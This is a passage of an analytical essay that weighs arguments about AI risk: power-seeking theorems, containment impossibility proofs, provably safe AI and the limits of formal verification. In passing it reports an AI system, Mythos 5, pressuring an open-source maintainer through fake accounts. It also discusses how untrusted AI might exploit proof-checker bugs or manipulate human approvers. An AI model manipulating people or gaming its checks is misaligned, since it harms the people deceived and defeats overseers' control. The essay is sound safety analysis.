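Anyone who rejects modal collapse because they think some things could have been otherwise can also conclude, since Scott's version is valid, that at least one of its axioms is false. Later philosophers, including C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting, changed the axioms to avoid the collapse, and the provers confirmed that their versions are valid and avoid it.

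In the Lean 4 study, Benzmüller re-proved that Gödel-style assumptions rule out a being with all the non-positive properties. He also re-proved a rival argument, in which mirror-image assumptions that negate the original ones make an "Evil-like" being exist necessarily. The software accepts both proofs, so anyone who wants to believe in only one of these beings needs a reason from outside the logic.

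### Theorems about agents that seek power

Much of the support for the danger argument's "if" premise comes from the idea of instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that agents with very different final goals would find the same things useful, such as survival and resources, and would therefore probably pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a mathematical theory of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

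Suppose an agent is at a fork it can never return to. If it goes left, it ends up switched off. If it goes right, it enters a room where it can choose between two permanent end states, "work" and "play". Suppose also that the reward for each of the three end states is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of the three are on the right, so going right is best with probability 2/3.

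The theorems don't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any three different rewards, say 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the three end states in six ways. "Off" gets the 3 in only two of them, so going right is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues generalise this count to any reward function. They consider every way of swapping its rewards among the states and ask which action is best for more of the resulting functions.

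The proof pairs these functions up. If going left is best under one function, swapping its rewards for "off" and "work" gives another under which going right is best, so going right is best under at least as many functions as going left. The same reasoning applies whenever one side's options include a copy of the other's, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set of options into part of the larger one.

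The researchers also define power, as the average value of the best plan that is available from a state:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *V*\* is the total reward from the best plan starting there. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets for starting in *s*, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

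If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. This 2/3 is an average reward, whereas the two in three above was a probability.

The tendency becomes much stronger in larger worlds. With 999 end states on the right and only "off" on the left, being switched off is best for one reward function in 1,000. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who is about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of end states by going another way. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die straight away, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring.

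Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They acknowledged that they had not proved this, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking, in their sense, disempowers others.

### From the theorems to a real model

The theorems are correct, but an argument that uses them to support the danger claim must also assume that a trained model resembles an optimal agent, that a count of reward functions is evidence about which goals a model is likely to have, and that an agent keeping its options open would disempower people.

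Real models are not optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) partly answer this objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They prove similar results for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes, whether or not it picks the best one. The results depend on being able to redirect the agent's choice by changing its target. If a fork has many more outcomes on one side, more targets would send the agent that way.

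This still leaves the question of what the target is. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". In an essay the same year, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that people should not expect policies to do this by default. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and a model trained this way need not have reward as its goal. A quick inference from Turner's theorems to danger therefore repeats the equivocation on "optimises", and his own later essay gives a reason against it. The danger claim could still be true, since a model could come to have reward, or something worse, as its goal, but that requires evidence.

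In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to estimating how likely an agent is to behave badly by counting the possible sets of values that would lead it to. Most people deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could, in principle, rob, blackmail or murder her instead. If we swap around the values they give these outcomes, most of the resulting arrangements favour a crime. Nobody concludes that a typical helper only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad argues that the same is true of a capable model with reasonable training.

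He also applies the theorems to a case where they favour harmless behaviour. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in which it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the other side still has only "work" and "play", then by the same arithmetic as in the original fork, Dreamland is best 98 times in 100. Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them alike. In that case the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including in the original fork.

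Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They noted that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice and that designers try to choose good ones, though they thought it might still be hard to find one without bad incentives. Thorstad is right that the claim that this is hard needs its own argument. Dreamland works because it shows that the "two in three" depends on how one divides the world into states, and the theorem provides no rule for doing so.

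His reasons for optimism are weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it said no on moral grounds. The Mythos 5 replays are a good reason not to rely on such answers.

Finally, the argument moves from keeping options open to disempowering people. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people treat as one when they talk about instrumental convergence: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would probably pursue it, and that many would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things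 too. The theorems are mostly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and they do not come close to establishing the third claim.

He may be asking for slightly too much. The argument he is criticising, taken from Carlsmith, is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, so it could succeed even if most agents would not seek such power. But someone who claims that a particular model is dangerous does need a reason to think it is one of those systems.

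### What follows from random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would have desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that when it compares two acts with different expected consequences in a one-off choice, its desires are equally likely to favour either act. This is because his assumptions are symmetrical, so every set of desires that favours one act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other.

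He does find some biases. When there are three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the probabilities of choosing three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%, and the most predictable act is the most likely. Over a series of decisions, the agent also tends to preserve its desires and to prefer acts that give it more choices later, as at the fork. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, it would be irrational for an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible to take over the world first.

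Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow also thinks that the arguments rely too heavily on their definitions of power. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, then power is useful to everybody by definition. But free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody predicts that superintelligent robots will hoard them. Turner had run into a related problem in an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. He softened one of his claims there because a link he had shown was "a bit tautological", with both sides of the equation depending on the same variable.

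These results count against the view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, but they are much less reassuring about the size of the risk. Gallow proves that in a realistic decision among *n* acts, an agent with random desires has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of choosing any given one. With three acts, that is at least 25%, which is far too high if one of them would disempower humanity. The risk therefore depends largely on whether a trained model's desires are anything like random. Gallow doubts that they are, since training an agent for a task might well make it more likely to want to do that task. He concludes that the dangers call for careful empirical work, because they are hard to identify by reasoning alone.

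### An impossibility proof about containment

Some theorems seem to support the danger claim more directly. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no method of containment can be guaranteed to work. They relied on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

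Suppose a checker could always determine whether running a program would harm people. To find out whether a harmless program halts, we could add an instruction at the end that harms somebody. The new program would do harm exactly when the original halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker exists.

This argument is valid, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, which developers don't need. Some programs are easy to check, such as one that prints a word and then ends. For harder cases, a cautious developer can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it clears. Developers can also use only designs that are easy to check, or set a time limit, since they can test whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour somewhere it can do no damage.

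The argument also proves too much. It relies only on a superintelligence's ability to run any program, which a laptop with enough memory also has. If the proof showed that nobody could contain a superintelligence, it would also show that nobody could contain a laptop. A particular neural network may still be extremely hard to check, and any proof that it is safe would need a formal definition of harm, but these difficulties are unrelated to the halting problem.

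### What a model has to contain

The fork and the halting problem are easy to reason about because they leave out almost all the detail of the real world. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model would have to include before we could learn anything from it about an argument that AI could cause human extinction.

In one example, Alice builds a rocket and points it straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. They decide to settle the matter with a model, which doesn't have to be accurate. A two-dimensional one could be good enough. But a model in which the Moon stands still is useless, however carefully they solve it, because Bob's argument is about the Moon moving. A model in which the Moon moves but has no diameter also fails, though this flaw is harder to notice.

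The researchers apply the same method to the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. For each step of a typical argument for it, they identify something a model must contain.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot fully specify what they value | "Human", "harm" and similar concepts are not basic parts of the model | A world with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
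| A badly specified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcome represents extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful agent can get round restrictions | At least one way round: other agents to influence, copies of itself, restrictions it can tamper with, or possibilities its designer did not foresee | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

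The modeller must also have chosen the model because it is a reasonably accurate picture of what it represents. The rules of chess, for example, are a good model of chess but a poor model of a medieval war. For a theoretical argument to be rigorous, an outstanding team of experts should also be able to find nearly optimal strategies for the goals of interest and prove that they are nearly optimal. This is possible for some variants of poker but not for the real world.

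But every item in the table makes a model harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model rich enough to be informative might be too complex for anyone to analyse rigorously. Experiments might require people to build the systems they are worried about. If so, the process that leads to extinction could be real even though current scientific methods can't detect it.

The fork fails the test in almost every row. It contains no people, so none of its outcomes can represent extinction, and the agent cannot dismantle anything or tamper with the switch. A theorem about keeping options open doesn't need these features, but without them it cannot do much to support this argument for extinction. The same test applies to reassuring models. If a simulated agent never wipes out humanity in a world without people, that gives us no reason to feel safer.

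Their pessimism is a conjecture, and there are some ways around the difficulties. The list comes from one argument for one hypothesis, so other arguments may not need everything on it. The safety claim, for example, requires the model to include people who can lose control, but those people don't have to die. Researchers may also not need to find nearly optimal strategies, since they can sometimes prove a limit on what any strategy could achieve without knowing the best one. AI systems that are good at mathematics may solve models that human teams could not.

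Kovarik and colleagues themselves suggest another approach, dividing the problem into independent parts and giving each its own manageable model. One model might cover how agents get round restrictions, and another what happens when a goal leaves out something people value. Somebody would then have to argue that the parts are independent and together cover the real situation, and that argument would probably be informal.

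## What a proof of safety would and would not establish

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe, so that people can rely less on informal arguments. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of such approaches, which they called guaranteed safe AI. Each one needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. It also needs a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. Anyone can then run the proof through a proof checker.

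### A proof about a drug pump

Suppose a hospital lets an AI model choose how much of a drug a pump puts into a patient's blood each hour. The hospital doesn't trust the model, so it puts a short program called the gate between the model and the pump. If the model requests more than 5 units, the gate allows only 5.

The world model is that half the drug in the blood disappears every hour. If *x* is the level after one dose and *d* is the next dose, the level after that next dose is

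*x*′ = *x*/2 + *d*

The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 units. The system is the gate, which keeps *d* at 5 or less. The patient starts with none of the drug, so the level starts within the limit. If *x* is at most 10, then *x*/2 is at most 5, and adding a dose of at most 5 brings the total to at most 10. The level therefore stays within the limit after every dose.

This is true whatever the AI model requests, even if the model were trying to poison the patient. No amount of testing the model could give the hospital that assurance. But the proof is about a mathematical description, which can be wrong in ways the checker cannot detect.

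The world model might not fit the patient. Someone with failing kidneys might keep 70% of the drug each hour instead of 50%. Three doses of 5 units would then take the level to 5, 8.5 and finally 10.95, which is over the limit, and further doses would push it towards 17. A more careful proof might show that the level stays within the limit for 99.9% of patients, but that figure would depend on an assumption about how many patients have failing kidneys.

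The specification might leave something out. A gate that never lets any of the drug through keeps the level below 10 units, but the patient may die of the untreated illness. Or a second drug might make 8 units lethal. The checker only confirms that the gate meets the specification, so it can't detect dangers the specification leaves out.

The system in the proof is a mathematical function, but the real gate runs on a physical computer. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that a program can flip bits in one row by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, which makes the charge leak. They produced these errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015 a team at Google used this attack, known as rowhammer, to give a program with no special privileges full control of a computer.

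If the computer stores the gate's limit of 5 as 00000101, one flipped bit can turn it into 00001101, which is 13. This can happen even if the hospital has a correct proof that no other program's instructions ever write to that part of memory, because the attacking program can flip the bit just by reading nearby rows.

Rounding can cause similar trouble. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics. The usual proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops the proof checker Lean, cites an attack by Mironov that exploited this rounding to break the privacy guarantee.

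Finally, the checker is itself a program, and a bug in it could let a false proof through.

### Provable security in cryptography

Cryptographers have decades of experience with this kind of guarantee. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption method that people came to call "provably secure". MIRI's 2013 essay *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* uses this method to explain why that phrase misleads people.

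In Rabin's method, the sender squares the message, divides the result by a public number *n*, and transmits the remainder. The number *n* is the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently recover messages could also efficiently find the two primes. Mathematicians believe that finding them is very hard when *n* is large, but nobody has proved it, so the method's security has always been conditional on that assumption.

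Ron Rivest soon pointed out a worse problem, that an attacker might trick the owner of the primes into decrypting something. If *n* is 77, for example, the attacker can pick 10, square it to get 100, and ask the owner to decrypt the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner replies with 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. A reply of 32 would reveal the other, 11.

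Rabin's theorem was still true. The attack works for the same reason as his proof, since both turn the ability to decrypt into a way of finding the primes. The proof left out the possibility that the owner would do the decrypting for the attacker.

MIRI gives other examples of attackers using information that a security proof ignored. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Others have broken systems by measuring how much power a computer uses while it decrypts. Sometimes the proof itself contains an error that nobody notices at first. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later another team showed that the scheme was easy to break.

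The essay concludes that proofs can raise confidence but never to 100%, because the specification or the proof could always be wrong. That seems right. It also says of AI that "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work". Its examples do not support this, because they show failures in systems that had been proved correct.

### Where verified software goes wrong

Computer-checked proofs should catch errors like the one in the signature scheme, and several groups have looked for bugs in software that comes with such proofs. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported on Csmith, a tool that writes random programs to test compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. The researchers found 325 bugs, with some in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, whose developers had proved most of the translation correct.

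*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a programmer describes having an AI agent run 105 million tests on lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean.

| Software | Bugs in the parts that the proofs covered | Bugs elsewhere |
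|---|---|---|
| CompCert | No wrong translations | Six wrong translations in an unverified early stage, and two bugs from an incomplete description of the processor |
| Three distributed systems | None in the protocols | 11 in the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk, three in the verification tools, and two in the specifications |
| lean-zip | No memory errors | One in the software that runs Lean programs, and one in a file reader that nobody had verified |

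The proofs were effective. The Utah researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make the latest version of CompCert produce wrong code and could not, though they did find a handful of crashes in CompCert. Fonseca and colleagues searched verified systems for more than eight months and found no protocol errors, whereas mature systems without proofs had many.

The remaining bugs mostly came from false assumptions. Verdi, one of the distributed systems, was built on the assumption that a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. CompCert's formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler sometimes produced an instruction that the processor couldn't represent. Another program caught the mistake. Two bugs in the verification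 tools were more alarming because they could make the tools approve incorrect programs.

These are small samples, and the three distributed systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in the operating system or hardware. Still, the bugs they found lay at the boundary between the verified code and everything else, typically in components of only a few hundred lines. They built a tool to test that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

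Testers can thoroughly check a few hundred lines of code. An AI agent that browses the internet and talks to strangers has a much larger boundary, which includes every website and person it can influence, so we should not expect a proof about it to be as reliable as CompCert's.

### The case for proof against an adversary

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is nonetheless the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI. They start from the difference between ordinary failures and a hostile opponent. Suppose the gate on the drug pump has a bug that makes it obey one particular 64-bit request, whatever the dose. The chance that 30,000 random tests include that request is less than one in 100 trillion, but an adversary who can read the code might find it in minutes.

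They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may well find.

This inference holds only if "no proof" means that no proof of any length exists. A developer usually knows only that nobody has found one. A computer with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, so a safety property could be true and have no proof short enough to write down. An unproved system may therefore have no flaw, but the developer can't tell. That is a good reason to want a proof when the adversary is much better than the testers at finding flaws.

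Tegmark and Omohundro's other main argument is that people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but one program that checks proofs in ordinary mathematics is only about 300 lines long. An AI system that nobody trusts could therefore write a program and prove that it meets a specification, while people keep control of the specification and the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips that will not run programs without such proofs, and DNA synthesis machines that will not operate without them. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first.

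Most of the resulting systems would be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code. They acknowledge that an AI may need to be as capable as a human before it can do this with its own knowledge, and that by then it may be too late.

They also put off formalising requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier ones. For example, they think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But when Mythos 5 pressured the open-source maintainer with fake accounts, a proof that only the maintainer could accept new code would have remained true even if the maintainer had given in.

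Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to manipulate people. They propose building precise conditions for each dangerous action into secure hardware, so that persuading a small group would not be enough to permit the action. This would help, but someone still has to choose the conditions, and any condition that depends on a person's approval is only as reliable as that person.

### Dickson, Omohundro and the physical world

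The main objection long predates this proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes James Fetzer's 1988 argument that the term "program verification" equivocates between an algorithm, which is a logical structure that people can prove things about, and a running program, which is a physical process. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) extends the point to agents. To verify an agent's effects on the physical world, developers would need a complete model of that world from which they could predict those effects.

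In 2024 Andrew Dickson applied this kind of objection to provably safe AI. He argued that the physical and social effects people worry about are too complex to model in the way a proof requires. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology do not have "anything like complete symbolic rule sets".

Omohundro replied that physicists have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws behind everyday life, in the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Engineers have built on it with formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and with design rules for safe systems. He also thought that critics were imagining the wrong task, because people can design systems to be verifiable and so don't need to verify arbitrary ones.

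Omohundro's first point is weaker than it looks, because knowing the fundamental laws of physics doesn't give anyone a model they can calculate with or tell them where all the particles are. In the discussion that followed, one participant doubted that anyone could predict the details of how water freezes under pressure from those laws alone, without having seen experiments. Another defended Omohundro's physics, saying that a magically powerful computer could calculate water's freezing point from the laws, but thought that the sceptics were probably right about formal verification.

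The point about design is much stronger, as the drug pump shows. Suppose the hospital lowers the gate's limit from 5 units to 3. If a patient keeps at most 70% of the drug each hour, a level of 10 falls to at most 7, and the next dose brings it back to at most 10. The hospital now needs only a safety margin and an upper bound on how much of the drug patients keep, which doctors can justify with ordinary evidence. It no longer needs to know exactly how each patient's kidneys work. So Dickson is wrong if he means that a proof always needs a complete model of the world.

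But a margin works only if somebody knows which quantity to limit. Another participant asked how anyone would prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of that server and of everything else the program could affect. The participant expected the equivalent problem for synthetic DNA and human biology to be much harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but calls sound abstractions of physical laws "challenging to construct".

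When someone asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe, he answered that he was focusing on protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. He wants software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. This is a more realistic goal, but a proof of it would establish only that a model has limited opportunities to disempower people, whereas the safety claim is about what the model would do if it had one. A participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location. Omohundro agreed that this was "potentially huge", and said that his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

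### The research programmes in 2026

The largest practical test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building open-source tools for formal modelling and proof, because AI was improving faster than it had expected. ARIA also now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so it puts more weight on making society resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme set a good precedent. That programme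 put verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by hired testers.

The revised thesis still leaves a need for judgement. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will need better tools to check these. One proposal is to monitor running systems for observations that don't fit the world model. The pump, for example, could measure the drug level in the patient's blood and stop if it is higher than the formula allows, which would catch the kidney problem before it did much harm. Monitoring would be less useful if the first sign of a bad world model were an AI system taking control.

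Ammann also leaves open how much the programme depends on AI systems being reasonably aligned. A checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy model, but the model could do subtler damage if it helps write the specification.

Two new institutes are at an earlier stage. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, co-founded one of them, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and announced it that September. He wants to find out what neural networks have learned and how they make decisions, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman says that "we don't have the right ideas yet", so the institute's task is to find those ideas rather than to prove one chosen theorem. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he again presents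 mathematics as a way to understand a technology precisely and reproducibly.

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Adam Tauman Kalai, an AI safety researcher who left OpenAI to start it. They want to define safety precisely, work out what is achievable under stated assumptions, and design mechanisms with guarantees that people can analyse before using them. They also plan to study whether such guarantees survive when people combine several systems, and to prove that some goals are impossible. Developers would then know which promises not to rely on.

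Cryptography is an encouraging example for RESI, because cryptographers turned a vague idea of secrecy into definitions that have lasted for decades. But they needed attacks to get the definitions right. After attacks like Rivest's, they wrote stricter definitions in which the attacker can ask for decryptions. If a definition of safety for a superintelligent system is wrong, people might not get the chance to correct it.

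### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving things about software was the labour involved, and AI is quickly removing that obstacle. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built lean-zip in about two months with roughly 660 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, says in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated an existing compression library and proved the result correct, which people had not expected to be possible yet. Only a few months earlier, Tegmark had reported in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that AI successfully wrote verified code 82% of the time in Dafny but only 27% of the time in Lean.

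Anthropic has since produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. It is too long for anyone to read in full, but nobody has to. In a 2005 message quoted in MIRI's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explained that if the axioms are consistent, a formal proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten. Each step of an informal argument adds a chance of error, whereas every step of a formal proof relies on the same axioms and checker.

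This relies heavily on the checker being correct. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that could make the proof checker Lean accept a proof of any statement, although Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that it did not affect the recommended way to check proofs from an untrusted source. A second bug, which Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed six days later, did affect that method. It had let Lean accept a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that Ramana Kumar had produced with help from AI. The developers say they pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

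In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a third problem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a tiny fake proof of the theorem as correct.

This is no reason to doubt the 13-million-line proof in particular, but it matters for the plan to accept proofs from untrusted AI systems, which would have a motive to look for bugs in the checker. The obvious defence is to use several checkers written independently by different people. Another checker, nanoda, did not have the bug that Kumar exploited, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both. More checkers would make this harder, and Lean FRO has promised to invest in them. These bugs are serious, but programmers know how to find and fix them.

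Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to choose the right statement to prove, which is harder. In a Lean community discussion (2025), one participant called for serious thought about how to specify target theorems, so that people could check that a proof establishes what they meant. Even Fermat's Last Theorem has to be stated with some care. It concerns positive whole numbers, and it would be false if zero were allowed, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. But mathematicians can at least read the whole statement in a few seconds and agree on what it should be.

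Software specifications leave more room for mistakes. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any file under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original file. That theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged. Notation can also cause errors. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 10 − 50 equals 0. An engineer who recorded drug levels as natural numbers might write the pump's specification as "10 minus the level is at least 0". Every level meets this, including 50, and an AI system could easily prove it without examining the gate.

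Proofs that are easy to produce can help catch such mistakes. The engineer could ask the AI to prove that a level of 50 violates the specification, and would learn from its failure that something was wrong. She could also ask whether a gate that never gives the drug meets the specification. If the AI proved that it does, she would know to add a minimum dose. Fonseca and colleagues recommend proving properties of specifications for this reason, and ARIA wants tools that suggest edge cases people haven't considered. Such checks could make specifications much better, but somebody still has to recognise that a strange case is unacceptable.

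That will be hardest for the safety claim itself, because people do not yet agree on what counts as trying to disempower someone. A proof could more realistically support one assumption in the company's repaired argument about its 1,000 tasks, that the model's computers had no connection to the internet. Engineers could prove that the software on those machines never opens a connection. They would still have to check the cables and make sure nobody carries the model's code out on a memory stick and runs it somewhere else.

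## How doubt adds up along a chain of premises

Each premise of an argument about advanced AI adds some doubt of its own, unlike the steps of a computer-checked proof. These arguments usually have only a handful of premises, but even someone who is fairly confident of every premise may have little reason to believe the conclusion.

### Adams's bound

Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, *u*. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the conclusion *C* of a valid argument can't be more uncertain than its premises *P*1 to *Pn* put together:

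*u*(*C*) ≤ *u*(*P*1) + *u*(*P*2) + … + *u*(*Pn*)

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. So the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is in turn at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

If ten premises each have a probability of 0.99, their uncertainties add up to 0.1, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. If each premise has a probability of only 0.9, the uncertainties add up to 1 and the lower bound falls to 0. The conclusion's probability can actually be that low, as a fair lottery with ten tickets and exactly one winner shows. For each ticket, the premise that it will lose has a probability of 0.9, but together the ten premises imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

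In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine (1975) add that the worst case is always possible when an argument needs all its premises. This makes very high confidence hard to guarantee. In the earlier example, where the harm from a disaster would be 999 times the benefit of release, the developer needed a credence above 0.999 that release was safe. To guarantee that with ten essential premises, the developer would need an average uncertainty of at most about 1 in 10,000 per premise.

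An argument gives a stronger guarantee if its conclusion still holds when a few premises are false. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats relies on all 1,000 answers, whose uncertainties add up to 10, so it has no guaranteed minimum probability above zero. But the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats fails only if at least 30 of the 629 "Democrat" answers are wrong. On average 6.29 of them would be wrong, so the chance of 30 or more can't exceed 6.29/30, or about 21%.

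That 21% holds regardless of how the errors are related. If they were independent, the chance would be less than one in a billion. Adams and Levine call some valid arguments "deceptively deductive" because they look like pure logic but give no assurance without assuming that the errors are independent.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but apologises in the preface for the mistakes it must contain. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

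Suppose a writer's book makes 500 claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. She should then expect about five mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that there are none is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. She can accept any one claim despite a 1% doubt, but the combined doubt across all 500 is too large to ignore.

The same thing can happen when a company asks experts to sign off on a safety argument one assumption at a time. If the argument needs 40 assumptions and the experts have a credence of 0.98 in each, the bound guarantees a credence of only 0.2 in the conclusion. Approving each assumption separately is therefore not enough to approve the whole argument, and somebody also has to assess how likely it is that all 40 assumptions are true together.

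### Multiplying instead of adding

Adams's bound covers the worst case, so someone who knows how the premises depend on one another can often improve on it. The probability that A and B are both true is exactly the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. For a longer list, each new factor is the probability of the next premise given that all the earlier ones are true.

The difference can be large. Here is the probability that ten premises are all true:

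| Credence in each premise | Worst case | Premises are independent | Premises are all true or all false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

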